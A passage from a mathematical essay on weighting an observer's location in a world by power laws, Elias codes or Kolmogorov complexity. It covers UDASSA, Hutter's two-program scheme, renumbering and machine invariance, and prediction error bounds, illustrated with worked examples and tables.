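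In d dimensions, a weighting proportional to r^(−β) has a finite sum only if β exceeds d. This rules out an inverse-square law in three dimensions. An inverse-cube law is the borderline case and also fails, as 1/n does on a line. In four-dimensional spacetime the exponent must exceed 4. If the cells are numbered outward from the origin, a cell at distance r gets a number n proportional to r^d, so r^(−β) is proportional to n^(−β/d). This is the one-dimensional weighting n^(−α) with α = β/d, and its sum is finite only if α exceeds 1, which means β must exceed d.

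Encoding each coordinate separately and adding the code lengths gives weights that sum properly but favor places near the axes. With gamma on each coordinate, the cell (1000, 1, 1) takes 19 + 1 + 1 = 21 bits, while the cell (577, 577, 577), at almost the same distance from the origin, takes 57. Numbering all cells with positive coordinates in order of distance from the origin removes this difference. About 5 × 10^8 such cells lie within a distance of 1,000, and delta needs 37 bits for either of the two.

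In some worlds, the number of places grows faster with distance than it could in any fixed number of dimensions. If every place leads to two new ones, as in a branching tree, there are 2^r places at distance r, and weights that follow a power law in distance have an infinite sum whatever the exponent. The weight of a single place must shrink faster than 2^(−r) for the sum to converge, and a further factor of 1/r² is enough. Since n is about 2^r in such a world, this weight is about 1/(n · (log2 n)²), the same shape as delta on a line.

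## Should a location be weighted by its number or by its complexity?

A power law gives the most weight to the place numbered 1, so someone has to choose where the numbering starts. In a grid of cells, an agent could count outward from a corner, from the densest region, or from the cell where something first happened. The gamma, delta and omega codes and Rissanen's prior depend on the same choice, because their weights also shrink as n grows. Complexity weights, 2^(−K(n)), depend on the length of the shortest program that prints n, so they are much less sensitive to the order in which places are numbered.

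### Renumbering the places

Suppose two agents share a world model and number its places identically, except that the numbers 2 and 2^100 are swapped. Under an inverse-square law, the first agent needs 2.7 bits to specify the place it calls 2, while the second, which calls that place 2^100, needs 200.7 bits. Their prior probabilities for the place differ by a factor of 2^198. With the delta code, the lengths are 4 and 113 bits.

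With complexity weights, the disagreement is much smaller. A program that prints 2^100 needs the exponent and a routine that decodes it and computes the power. The exponent takes 11 bits in delta code, and the routine has a fixed length of c bits. The two agents' code lengths therefore differ by at most about 11 + c bits. If the agents had swapped place 2 with place 2^1,000,000, their code lengths would differ by 1,999,998 bits under the inverse-square law and by at most about 28 + c bits under complexity weights.

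Swapping two places changes the weights under a power law by a large but finite factor, but moving infinitely many places can change them by factors with no upper bound. For example, let σ swap every odd number m from 3 upward with 2^m, so that 3 trades with 8 and 5 with 32, and leave all other numbers alone. Under a power law with exponent α, the weight of each such place m then shrinks by a factor of (2^m / m)^α, which grows without bound as m increases.

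For complexity weights, one constant covers all places at once. Take the shortest program for n and put a routine that computes σ in front of it. The result prints σ(n), so

K(σ(n)) ≤ K(n) + c.

A program can also undo any computable renumbering σ by trying 1, 2, 3, … until σ gives the right number, so K(n) ≤ K(σ(n)) + c′. No weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c or 2^c′, however many places σ moves.

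The constants are small only if σ has a short description. Swapping place 2 with a place whose number is a random thousand-digit binary string changes K by roughly 1,000 bits, because describing the swap takes about that many bits. Complexity weights protect an agent against simple differences of convention, such as counting from the other end or in a spiral, but not against an arbitrary shuffle.

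No computable weighting that is positive everywhere is stable, even up to a constant factor, under every computable renumbering. Given such a weighting π, an algorithm can build a renumbering that changes the weights by unbounded factors. At step j it takes the smallest number m that it has not yet moved, searches for another unmoved number m′ with π(m′) < 2^(−j) · π(m), and swaps the two. The search always succeeds because the weights shrink toward zero. Every number is eventually swapped, and the swap at step j changes both weights by a factor of more than 2^j. An agent therefore has to choose between weights it can compute and weights with this stability.

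### Dominance

Complexity weights are not the only weights that renumbering changes by at most a constant factor. It changes the weights 2^(−2K(n)) by at most the square of the factor for complexity weights, yet they fall off about as fast as an inverse-square law at most places. Unlike complexity weights, they lack dominance, the property of being at least a fixed fraction of every computable weighting.

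For complexity weights, dominance follows from the fact that a fixed program can decode any computable code. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* prove the existence of a dominant weighting by another route, which shows where the guarantee comes from. List the candidate weightings as w₁, w₂, w₃, … and mix them:

Σ 2^(−i) · wᵢ(n).

No term is negative, so the mixture is at least 2^(−i) · wᵢ(n) for each i. An agent that uses the mixture in effect spreads its belief over all the weightings, and at any location it needs at most i bits more than an agent that chose wᵢ from the start.

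The proof needs an algorithm that produces the list. No algorithm can list exactly the computable weightings, because their mixture would then be computable and would dominate them all. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) states that no computable measure does this. An algorithm can, however, list all the weightings that it can approximate from below. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* compares this with the fact that there is a universal set among the sets of numbers an algorithm can list, but not among those whose membership an algorithm can always decide. By Levin's coding theorem, the mixture of the weightings that can be approximated from below equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor.

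The constant has a useful interpretation. For Solomonoff's prior over sequences, *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* gives it as about 2^(−K(ρ)), where ρ is the rival distribution. The corresponding bound for locations is

K(n) ≤ log2 1/π(n) + K(π) + c.

If π is gamma or an inverse-square law, K(π) is small. A weighting that takes 500 bits to specify can beat complexity weights by about 500 bits, but only because its designer put that much information into it. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page describes the same guarantee for sampling assumptions in general, with a bound on the likelihood ratio that depends only on the complexity of the rival assumption.

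Dominance also implies that renumbering the places changes their complexity weights by at most a constant factor. An algorithm can still approximate the new weights from below, so the original weights dominate them. The same argument in reverse shows that the new weights dominate the original ones. More generally, any two dominant weightings in this class dominate each other, so dominance determines the complexity weights up to a constant factor.

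### Hutter's two programs

Hutter reaches complexity weights without choosing a prior over places at all. Call his universe program q and his observer program s. In Hutter's formal version, a pair (q, s) is perfect if it reproduces all the data so far without a wrong bit, and among the perfect pairs the agent should choose the one with the smallest

Length(q) + Length(s).

It then keeps running both programs and uses the further output as its forecast. A theory that gets some bits wrong can still compete if one adds the length of a table that corrects its errors. Without the term for s, a short program that writes out every possible string would win, since its output contains the observer's data somewhere.

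Hutter illustrates the trade-off with astronomical tables from around 1600. The geocentric model describes the planets much as they look from Earth, so its observer program is simple. The heliocentric model needs an observer program that converts positions relative to the Sun into positions in Earth's sky. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better exactly when

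Length(q of G) − Length(q of H) > Length(s of H) − Length(s of G),

where G stands for geocentric and H for heliocentric. Moving the observer away from the center is worthwhile if it simplifies the world by more than it complicates the view. The heliocentric model also predicts more accurately, so the geocentric model needs a longer correction table.

Of the 111 bits Hutter estimates for one person's location, 75 are for identifying the Sun, a figure based on a rough count of stars. He assumes 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each and an average stellar lifetime of about 5 billion years. Since the universe is about 14 billion years old, he multiplies by 3 to include stars that have already died. One could instead give the observer's coordinates in space and time directly, which Hutter says takes more bits but still very few.

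These 111 bits are few compared with his guess for the length of the world program. He estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Even the shortest version would be 16,000 bits long, so the location would add only 0.7%.

The figures don't depend on complexity weights, since equal weights would give the same ones. Complexity matters for the rest of s, which Hutter's estimate leaves out. To sort the stars by creation date, s must include a sorting routine and a test for what counts as a star in the raw history of a universe, followed by similar tests for planets and people. This code has the same length for all candidates in one world, so it doesn't change the odds between the Sun and another star, but it can change the odds between worlds. Some stars also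 have indices with short descriptions, but at most 2^65 stars, about one in 800, can have code lengths of 65 bits or less.

### UDASSA

A similar idea came up earlier on an internet mailing list. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, founded the list to discuss whether all possible universes exist, and Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, asked what would be a reasonable prior for the universe one is in. That June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed four ways to assign probabilities to "observer-instants", the single moments of someone's experience:

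- the universal prior of the bit string that encodes the moment;
- the chance that random input makes a universal machine print that string;
- the universal prior of the world that contains the moment;
- the same prior divided by the number of such moments in that world.

The first two give the same probabilities for what one observes now. Dai rejected the third because worlds that just count upward would dominate it. These worlds have short programs and eventually produce an encoding of every possible moment. The fourth gives equal weights within each world, and Dai noted that it fails when a world has infinitely many observer-instants. The first two avoid this problem because they never count observers. If a moment is hard to locate in an infinite world, the programs that find it are long, so its weight is small.

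The position is now known as UDASSA, a name that comes from *UD + ASSA* by the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney (2005). Finney combined the universal distribution, which is roughly 2^(−K) for each bit string, with the "absolute self selection assumption", which says that one should reason as if one's present moment were a random draw from all observer-moments. The *Summary of UDASSA* conjectures that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe (Hutter's q) and another that selects the observer for output (Hutter's s).

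Within a week Finney had also published a list of difficulties, including one about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches at every quantum event. Finney (2005) argued in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that the program that locates an observer among so many branches would be enormous, leaving many-worlds with almost no weight. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a world with real chance receives the same penalty. Picking out one branch after k fair two-way splits takes k bits. A world model that treats the splits as coin tosses gives the observed results probability 2^(−k), for a log loss of k bits. Hutter's sum for probabilistic theories counts both on the same scale. Only a world whose apparent randomness comes from a short program would do better, and Finney concluded that quantum randomness might have to be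 of this kind.

Dai gave up the position in 2007, partly over the choice of universal machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, arrived at the same idea independently in 2011, according to the wiki page *UDASSA*. In an edit to *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, he acknowledged that Dai came first and wrote that the idea had cleared up some of his confusion about simulations and infinite cosmologies. He contrasted UDASSA, which applies complexity directly to the experience, with the usual procedure of using complexity to choose a universe and then counting the observers inside it.

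### World and claw

In a long 2021 examination of UDASSA, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two assumptions that its supporters tend to make together. In his terms, a program for someone's observations consists of a "world" and a "claw" that pulls the observations out of it. The first assumption is that the shortest such programs, when run, simulate a world and then extract one observer's data from it. The second is that one stretch of the program's code describes the world and a separate stretch describes the claw. If both hold, one can fix the world and compare observers by the length of their claws.

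Carlsmith has doubts about both assumptions, especially the second. A program that simulates physics and looks up an observer is surely shorter than one that lists gigabytes of sense data bit by bit, but there may be other options, since nobody has surveyed all the computable ways of producing the data. The second assumption could be wrong because a program that describes the world and the claw together might be shorter than one that describes them separately.

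A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity removes part of this second doubt. Write u for the world, u* for its shortest program, and K(n|u*) for the length of the shortest program that prints n when it can consult u* for free. Then, up to a constant,

K(u, n) = K(u) + K(n|u*).

The left side is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the world and the location, combining them in any way. The right side is the length of a program that outputs the world first and then the location. By the theorem, combining them can save at most a constant number of bits. The two parts may still not be independent, since the shortest description of the location may use the description of the world.

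The theorem also does not show whether the shortest program for the data produces a world at all. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, considers a closely related question. Building on Hutter, he supposes that a random program writes an endless sequence of "mind-states", each encoding a brain at one moment. An agent knows its present state a but not its position N in the sequence, so Leuenberger gives position n the probability m(n), the chance that a random program prints n. This equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. He proves that the total probability of being in state a is then m(a), up to a constant factor.

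The proof combines a program for the sequence and a program for the position into one program that prints a, so the total can't be much larger than m(a). Conversely, any program that prints a can serve as a "world" that contains a at a fixed, simple position, so the total can't be much smaller. Such a world consists of little more than the experience itself, so the theorem is compatible with the world-and-claw picture but isn't evidence for it.

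The same two steps work for gamma, or for any computable location weight that is positive at place 1. For example, an agent using an inverse-square law might be at place 2^100 of a world with program q. The true pair takes Length(q) + 200.7 bits. A rival program runs q, skips ahead 2^100 places and starts its output there, so the agent is at place 1 of the rival world. This pair takes about Length(q) + 12 + c bits. The agent will predict almost as well as one with complexity weights, but it will be nearly certain that the world's history starts with its first observation. Complexity weights remove this bias because they give the original world and the shortened one about equal weight. If the agent considers only a limited set of world models, the set may not include the shortened world, in which case the agent's predictions suffer too.

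### When the world helps to describe the place

An agent that weights locations by complexity still has to choose between K(n), which is the same in every world, and K(n|q), the length of the shortest program that prints n when given the world program q as input. The two can differ greatly. For example, Carlsmith imagines a world program that, read as a number, is also the number of a place in the world it generates.

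Suppose the world program q has 200 bits and no shorter program generates the same world. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, turns strings into numbers by writing a 1 in front and reading the result in binary. This converts q into the number n of a place, with n between 2^200 and 2^201. Without access to q, specifying n takes about 200 bits, since any much shorter description of n would also give a shorter program for the world. With access to q, it takes only a short, constant-length instruction to use the world program as the coordinate. The world and the place together therefore take about 400 bits under K(n) and little more than 200 under K(n|q), so using K(n|q) multiplies their weight by about 2^200.

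Carlsmith asks whether we should then expect to live at such a place. It does seem an odd thing for physics to favor, but favoring it has little effect on predictions. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the place gets 1/1,024 of the total weight. Taking this weight proportionally from all other places adds only 0.0014 bits to the code length of each.

A better reason to prefer K(n|q) is that many natural numberings depend on the world. One agent may sort stars by creation date, as Hutter does, and another by brightness. To convert one index to the other, a program has to run the world and find its stars. With K(n), the constant in the renumbering argument may therefore be as large as the length of q, which Hutter guesses is 16,000 bits. With K(n|q), the world program is given as input, so the constant covers only the two sorting routines and a test for stars. Leuenberger likewise conditions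 on the physical history of the universe when he splits the probability of a mind-state into a factor for the world and a factor for the observer.

### Weights that no one can compute

Bédard starts with Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that needs more than twenty syllables to describe. That phrase describes the number in fewer than twenty. A version of this argument for programs proves that no algorithm computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to find and print the first n with K(n) above one million. The threshold takes 28 bits in delta code, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. Even if that length is large, a high enough threshold makes the program shorter than the complexity of the number it prints, which is a contradiction.

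An agent can still approximate K from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed n so far. It generally can't tell whether it will find a shorter one. Finney wrote that he knew of no bounds on the accuracy of such approximations. No computable bound can shrink to zero for every n, because it would make K computable. Finding a program that is ten bits shorter for one of two places can change the agent's odds between them by a factor of about a thousand. If the agent uses a fixed compression scheme instead, its weighting is computable, but some computable renumbering can change that weighting without limit.

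### The choice of machine

K(n) also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K(n) by at most a constant, but that constant can be large enough to reverse any comparison between places. Given a universal machine U and any place n₀, we can define a machine V that prints n₀ when its program is 0, and runs the rest of the program on U when the first bit is 1. V is also universal, but it gives n₀ a code length of one bit, and so a weight of 1/2, and adds one bit to the code length of every other place.

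Finney considered this a serious problem, because if heads is more likely under one machine and tails under another, they can't both be right about what people will see. He hoped that some machine would turn out to be the natural choice, though he thought it unlikely. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints Dai's reasons for leaving the position. One is that nobody knows what a justification for one particular machine would look like. Dai added that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. A prior limited to them gives probability zero to a device that solves the halting problem, whatever evidence for it turns up, and he worried that someone might build this prior into an AI.

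Complexity weights depend on the choice of machine, just as power laws depend on the choice of numbering, but the choice of machine does less harm. A simple renumbering can change a power-law weight by an unlimited factor, while two machines that can simulate each other with short programs give similar weights everywhere. How short those programs must be depends on the comparison. An interpreter that runs one ordinary programming language inside another often takes thousands of bits, far more than the 111 bits needed to single out one person from everyone in the same universe. The invariance theorem therefore can't determine which of two people, or two stars, should have more weight. Over a long stream of data, though, a fixed loss of a few thousand bits becomes unimportant.

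### Landmarks and round numbers

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* observes that "one billion" is easier to compress than 1,735,268,394, although the two numbers are about the same size. In delta code the exponent 9 takes 8 bits, so one billion takes 8 bits plus a constant. The second number takes 39 bits if it has no hidden pattern. Ignoring constants, weighting by complexity would therefore give the billionth location about two billion times the weight of location 1,735,268,394.

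Complexity weights concentrate on round places at every scale. The integers from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1 form a block of 2^k places. An algorithm can approximate the block's total weight from below, as a function of k, so by dominance the total is at most a constant times 2^(−K(k)). But a program for k needs only a fixed addition to print 2^k, so the place 2^k alone has at least another positive constant times 2^(−K(k)). That one place therefore holds at least a fixed fraction of its block's weight, however large the block. Delta divides each block's weight equally, so it would give place 2^100 only 2^(−100) of its block's weight.

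Complexity weights don't reduce the weight of ordinary places by much. Dividing 2^(−K(k)) equally within each block also gives a weighting that an algorithm can approximate from below, so complexity weights dominate it, and an agent at an unremarkable place needs only a constant number of bits more than it would with equal shares. The extra weight on round places matters more when the agent would observe the same things there as elsewhere, because no evidence can then correct it.

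Landmarks in space have the same effect, and it extends to their surroundings. If a place L has a short description, then the place d steps beyond it satisfies

K(L + d) ≤ K(L) + K(d) + c.

For most d, K(d) is a little more than log2 d, so in one dimension each doubling of the distance from a landmark adds about one bit to the location's description and roughly halves its weight. In three dimensions, each doubling adds about three bits. The wiki page on UDASSA describes this as especially hard to accept. Two people with equally vivid experiences would have different weights because one is closer to some natural origin, and a person's own weight would change as they walked through a park.

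The walk is a problem for theories that weight each moment separately. If a location is where an agent's observations start, as in a joint hypothesis, the agent keeps the same n for life. The wiki page discusses a similar remedy, in which a program finds an observer once and then follows it from moment to moment, but the difference between two people remains with either remedy.

Weights that shrink with n also have a landmark, place 1. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, part of an email exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Dai (1999) argued that an infinite universe needs a preferred point because no uniform distribution over infinitely many observers exists. He compared the point to a physical constant, which is somewhat arbitrary but still part of a complete theory. Bostrom objected that if everyone expects to be near the preferred point even though more people live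 elsewhere, more people will be wrong than under equal weights. Dai replied that there was no alternative unless infinitely small probabilities could be made to work. Bostrom's objection also applies to complexity weights, but they replace the single preferred point with many, one for each place that is easy to describe.

### Earlier steps or simpler steps

The choice between number and complexity is sharpest if there is only one world. Hutter points out that a single short program can run all other programs by switching between them after each step, and that using it as the world lengthens any theory by only a constant. The researcher Tamsin Leake proposes using this program as the only world hypothesis, so that all uncertainty is about location. Some observers should then count for more than others, and Leake suspects that this has to do with the time steps that compute them. It is still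 unclear whether steps should count for more because they come earlier or because they are more compressible.

Weighting by number and weighting by complexity treat slow worlds differently. Suppose the universal program spends a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of its time on each self-delimiting program of length ℓ, which is possible because the Kraft inequality guarantees that these fractions sum to at most 1. Step t of such a program then comes at about overall step n = 2^ℓ · t. A weight of roughly 1/n, as in delta, is about 2^(−ℓ) / t, which favors short programs that reach the observer quickly. A complexity weight is at least about 2^(−ℓ) · 2^(−K(t)), which favors short programs whose step number t is easy to describe.

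Suppose the observations begin in the world's thousandth state. If the physics is easy to compute and t is about 1,000², or one million, earliness adds about 20 bits to the program's length. If each new state takes twice as long to compute as the last and t is about 2^1,000, earliness adds about 1,000 bits. Complexity adds at most about 16 bits plus a constant in either case, because t can be computed from the number 1,000. Leake notes that if earliness counts, one could call worlds unreal if their physics requires solving problems that take exponential time. But Leake doubts that observation could confirm this, because a world with easily computed physics could contain people who only believe that they have seen such problems solved.

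Earliness also depends on the schedule. Hutter's version of the universal program lists all programs by length and works through the list diagonally, so a program of length ℓ is at about position 2^ℓ and first runs at around step 2^(2ℓ−1). A weight of 1/n then falls as 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). For a world program of 16,000 bits, this change of schedule lowers the prior by a factor of about 2^16,000, whereas it changes complexity weights by at most a constant factor that is the same for all worlds.

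## How does the tail change what the agent learns, and how fast?

An agent that spreads its weight over many locations predicts less accurately than a rival who knows the right one, and Bayes' rule gives the exact difference. Suppose the agent knows the world but not its own location, which is n. Let P(o) be the probability the agent gave to its observations so far, and P(o | n) the probability its rival gave to them. The posterior weight of n is π(n) · P(o | n) / P(o), so

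extra log loss so far = log2 [P(o | n) / P(o)] = log2 [posterior of n / π(n)].

The extra loss equals the number of bits by which the agent's confidence in the right location, n, has grown. Since no posterior exceeds 1, the extra loss is at most log2 1/π(n), the same bound as before, and it reaches this bound only if the agent becomes certain of n.

The same bound applies from any later moment onward. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) points out that after any observations the agent is still averaging over the same hypotheses, with posterior weights in place of prior ones. Its future extra loss is therefore at most log2 of 1 over the current posterior of n. Suppose there are two places with weight 1/2 each, one showing fair coin tosses and the other only ones. The agent is at the first and sees ten ones in a row. It has lost 1 bit, while a rival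 who knew about the coin has lost 10, so the agent is 9 bits ahead. But the posterior of the true place has dropped to 1/1,025, so the agent may lose about 10 bits more than the rival from then on, which would put it at most 1 bit behind over its whole life.

The bound is the code length of location n, so how fast it grows depends on the weighting. Doubling n doubles the bound for geometric weights with r = 1/2, adds α bits for a power law, and adds about 1.1 bits for Rissanen's prior at the millionth location. For most n, complexity weights behave much like Rissanen's prior. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that they lie between 1/(n · (log n)²) and 1/n for these n, up to constant factors.

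### A thousand zeros

Suppose a known world prints 1,000 zeros and then ones forever. The agent starts at place 101, so it sees 900 zeros before the first one. After t zeros it can rule out every place beyond m = 1,001 − t, because from there it would already have seen a one. Of the places that remain, only m itself would show a one next. The agent's probability of a one is therefore

π(m) / (π(1) + π(2) + … + π(m)).

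After 900 zeros, m is 101. With equal weights on places 1 to 1,000, the probability is 1/101. Delta code gives place 101 a weight of 2^(−11) and the first 101 places a total weight of 0.862, so the probability is 2^(−11)/0.862, or about 0.00057. The table shows how each agent's total loss divides between the 900 zeros and the first 1.

| Weighting | Probability of a one after 900 zeros | Bits lost on the zeros | Bits lost on the first one | Total |
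|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 1 to 1,000 | 0.0099 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Elias delta | 0.00057 | 0.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Elias gamma | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.00006 | 0.01 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Geometric, r = 1/2 | 2^(−101) | 0 | 101 | 101 |

Once the agent sees the first 1, it can work out exactly where it started, so it loses nothing afterwards, and each agent's total loss is log2 1/π(101). The agent with equal weights thinks it may have started anywhere in the first thousand places. It loses 3.3 bits on the 0s because it keeps allowing for an early switch to 1s. The other agents lose little on the 0s because they expect to be near the beginning. After 900 0s, the delta agent assigns probability 0.58 to having started at place 1, which would mean exactly 100 more 0s.

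All five agents consider a 0 more likely until the first 1 arrives, so each makes exactly one wrong guess, but they differ in how confident they are when they make it. At that point, the agent with equal weights assigns a probability of 0.01 to the next bit being a 1, the gamma agent about 0.0001, and the geometric agent 4 × 10^−31.

An agent starting at place 901 would lose 10 bits with equal weights, 16 with delta, 19 with gamma and 901 with geometric weights. But if the geometric weights were tuned in advance to an average location of 100, an agent at place 101 would lose 8.1 bits, less than any agent in the table.

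### How old is the world?

If we number places by time, an agent at place n starts observing when the world is n steps old. Suppose the agent finds something that must have taken at least n steps to form, and has no other clue to its location. The probability that the world is at least 2n steps old is then the tail mass from 2n onward divided by the tail mass from n onward.

For geometric weights this ratio is r^n, which tends to 0. The tail of a power law is proportional to n^(1−α), so the ratio is close to 2^(1−α) for every large n. Delta's tail is roughly 1/log2 n. Doubling n adds only 1 to log2 n, so the ratio tends to 1.

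Given that the world has reached age n, it has an even chance of having reached the age at which the tail is half its value at n. That age is n + 1 for geometric weights with r = 1/2, and 2n for gamma. For delta, it is the first age with twice as many binary digits as n, which is 2n² when n is a power of 2. For omega, it is 2^n.

| Weighting | Chance of at least 2n, given at least n (for n = 2^20) | Even-odds age |
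|---|---|---|
| Geometric, r = 1/2 | 2^(−1,048,576) | n + 1 |
| Elias gamma | 0.50 | 2n |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.50 | about 2n |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 0.93 | about 1,000n |
| Elias delta | 0.96 | 2n² |
| Elias omega | 0.996 | 2^n |

The agents therefore draw very different conclusions from evidence that the world is at least about a million steps old. The geometric agent is more than 99.9% sure that the world is less than ten steps older than that minimum. If the minimum then turns out to be two million steps, it will be just as sure that the world is less than ten steps older than the new minimum. The gamma agent's median estimate of the world's age is two million steps, the delta agent's is two trillion, and the omega agent's is a number with more than 300,000 digits.

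The omega weights seem absurd as an opinion about the age of a world, and even the delta weights are hard to defend. They look better if their only purpose is to limit the agent's losses, because a heavy tail adds few bits if the world is young and saves more if it is very old. After learning that n is at least 2^20, a delta agent needs 3.8 bits more than a gamma agent to specify location 2^20 itself, but 14.2 bits fewer to specify location 2^40.

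The differences shrink when the agent also has an upper limit on the age. If the agent knows only that the age is at least 2^20 and less than 2^22, the chance that the age is at least 2^21 is 1/3 for gamma and 1/2 for delta. In the thousand-zeros world, the agent has such a limit from its first observation, because a zero rules out every place beyond 1,000. That is partly why delta and gamma differ by only two bits there.

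### Voting and following the leader

Some agents have to give a single answer, 0 or 1, and are judged by how often they are wrong. In a known deterministic world, such an agent could take a weighted vote among the locations that still fit its observations. It could instead follow the leader, the surviving location with the most weight.

A weighted vote makes at most log2 1/π(n) mistakes, where π(n) is the prior weight on the true location n. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was on the wrong prediction, and the observation eliminates that weight. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the original weight is left. The true location is never eliminated, so π(n) ≤ 2^(−m), and therefore m ≤ log2 1/π(n).

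*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives the same explanation for the strong error bounds in universal sequence prediction. For an agent that also chooses actions, the halving argument fails, and the paper uses a weaker one in which each error eliminates at least one program. If the true program has K bits, the weaker argument allows about 2^K errors.

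An agent that follows the leader is in a similar position, because one mistake may eliminate only one location. If the weights decrease with n, location n has n − 1 locations ahead of it, so an agent there can make up to n − 1 mistakes. Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* gives an example in which this happens. Suppose the world is a table with 1,000 rows and the agent's location is the row it reads. Each row k before the last contains k − 1 ones followed by zeros. Row 1,000, where the agent is, contains only ones.

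Poland and Hutter give all rows equal weight, but suppose the weights follow an inverse-square law. One agent predicts with the leader, which is the remaining row with the most weight. It starts with row 1, which predicts a 0, and sees a 1. The new leader is row 2, which predicts a 0 for the second observation, and the agent sees another 1. This continues until the agent has made 999 mistakes. An agent that takes a weighted vote of the remaining rows makes only two. It is wrong on the first observation, because row 1 has 61% of the weight, and on the 999th, when only rows 999 and 1,000 are left and row 999 has slightly more weight. In between, the rows that predict a 1 always outweigh the single row that predicts a 0.

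The rows in this example are independent, but following the leader can also lead to many mistakes when the world is one long string and agents at different places read overlapping parts of it. Suppose the string consists of the blocks 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, up to a block with 999 ones, and then ones forever. The final run of ones starts at place 500,501. An agent there that follows the leader makes 1,000 mistakes, one for each block. That is about √(2n), where n is the agent's place. With inverse-square weights, the vote makes at most 38 mistakes.

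How fast the weights fall off makes no difference to an agent that follows the leader in a known deterministic world. Each observation either fits a location or rules it out, so only the order of the locations matters. Every strictly decreasing weighting, from geometric weights to Rissanen's prior, produces the same guesses. In the thousand-zeros world, such an agent at place 101 is certain that it will see another 0 when the first 1 arrives, so its log loss is infinite under any of these weightings.

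With equal weights, the number of mistakes depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose an agent at place 1 of the thousand-zeros world always chooses the latest surviving place. It starts with place 1,000, which predicts a 1 for the second observation, and moves back one place after each mistake, making 999 mistakes in all. If it always chooses the earliest surviving place, it makes none. An agent that follows the vote makes at most one mistake, when places 1 and 2 are tied.

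If a world is varied enough, no method can avoid all mistakes. Suppose 2^20 rows contain all strings of 20 bits. For any deterministic method, some row contains the opposite of every guess, so an agent in that row makes 20 mistakes. The average over all rows is 10 mistakes. With delta weights, the vote makes at most 29 mistakes in any row, so no deterministic method can improve on its worst case by more than 9. Hutter uses a similar counting argument to show that for most environments, the number of errors must grow in proportion to complexity.

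### Convergence when observations are random

In a world with real chance, even an agent that knows its location makes mistakes, so we have to compare its probabilities with the true ones. Let w be the prior weight of the true joint hypothesis, which is w(q) · π(n), or just π(n) if the agent knows the world. At each step, take the difference between the agent's probability and the true probability for every possible observation, square these differences and add them up. Solomonoff's theorem, which Hutter extends to any countable class of hypotheses, states that

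expected total of these squared errors over an infinite future ≤ ln 1/w.

The main step of the proof is the familiar bound on extra log loss, here in natural logarithms. The proof also uses the fact that the squared error at each step is at most the expected extra log loss at that step. The theorem does not assume that the observations are independent or that the world behaves the same way over time. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* shows that it also holds when each observation can take infinitely many values.

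Because the total is finite, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* also shows that the expected number of steps on which a probability is wrong by more than ε is at most (ln 1/w)/ε². For an agent at place 101 of a known world and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 760 steps with delta weights, 900 with gamma and 7,000 with geometric. These are worst-case figures for any world, and the expected number may be far lower in an easy one.

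The average error can be small even if rare errors are very large. Hutter reports a stronger result for a closely related distance, which uses the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total distance exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), or 0.7% for c = 10.

Convergence requires the true world and the true location to have positive weight. Every weighting without a cutoff gives each location some weight, so including the true world is the harder part. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a "grain of truth". When it holds, their embedded agents' predictions converge even though the other agents in the world are also learning. The agent needn't ever discover its location, because it can predict perfectly without telling apart two places that always produce the same probabilities.

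The tail has a direct effect on how quickly an agent can find its place. Suppose an agent has narrowed its location down to places 1 and 1,000,000. At place 1 its sensor shows ones half the time, and at place 1,000,000 three quarters of the time, independently at each step. If the agent is at the distant place, each observation gives it on average

3/4 · log2 (3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 · log2 (1/4 ÷ 1/2) ≈ 0.19 bits

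of evidence for the truth. It has to make up for the difference between the two places' code lengths. That takes about 143 observations with delta, 201 with gamma and 211 with an inverse-square law. With geometric weights and r = 1/2, it takes 5.3 million.

Agents usually make predictions in order to act on them. Hutter considers an agent that loses between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on its action and on what happens, and that always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under its own probabilities. If L is the expected total loss of a rival who knows the true probabilities, the agent's expected extra loss is at most

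D + √(4LD + D²), where D = ln 1/w.

In a deterministic world where some action always avoids any loss, L is 0 and the bound is 2D. If L is 1,000 and the agent is at place 101 of a known world, it loses at most 199 more than its rival if it uses gamma weights, and at most 604 more if it uses geometric weights. As L grows, the extra loss becomes negligible relative to L for any weighting that gives the true location positive weight, but the tail determines how long that takes.

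### Choosing a single hypothesis

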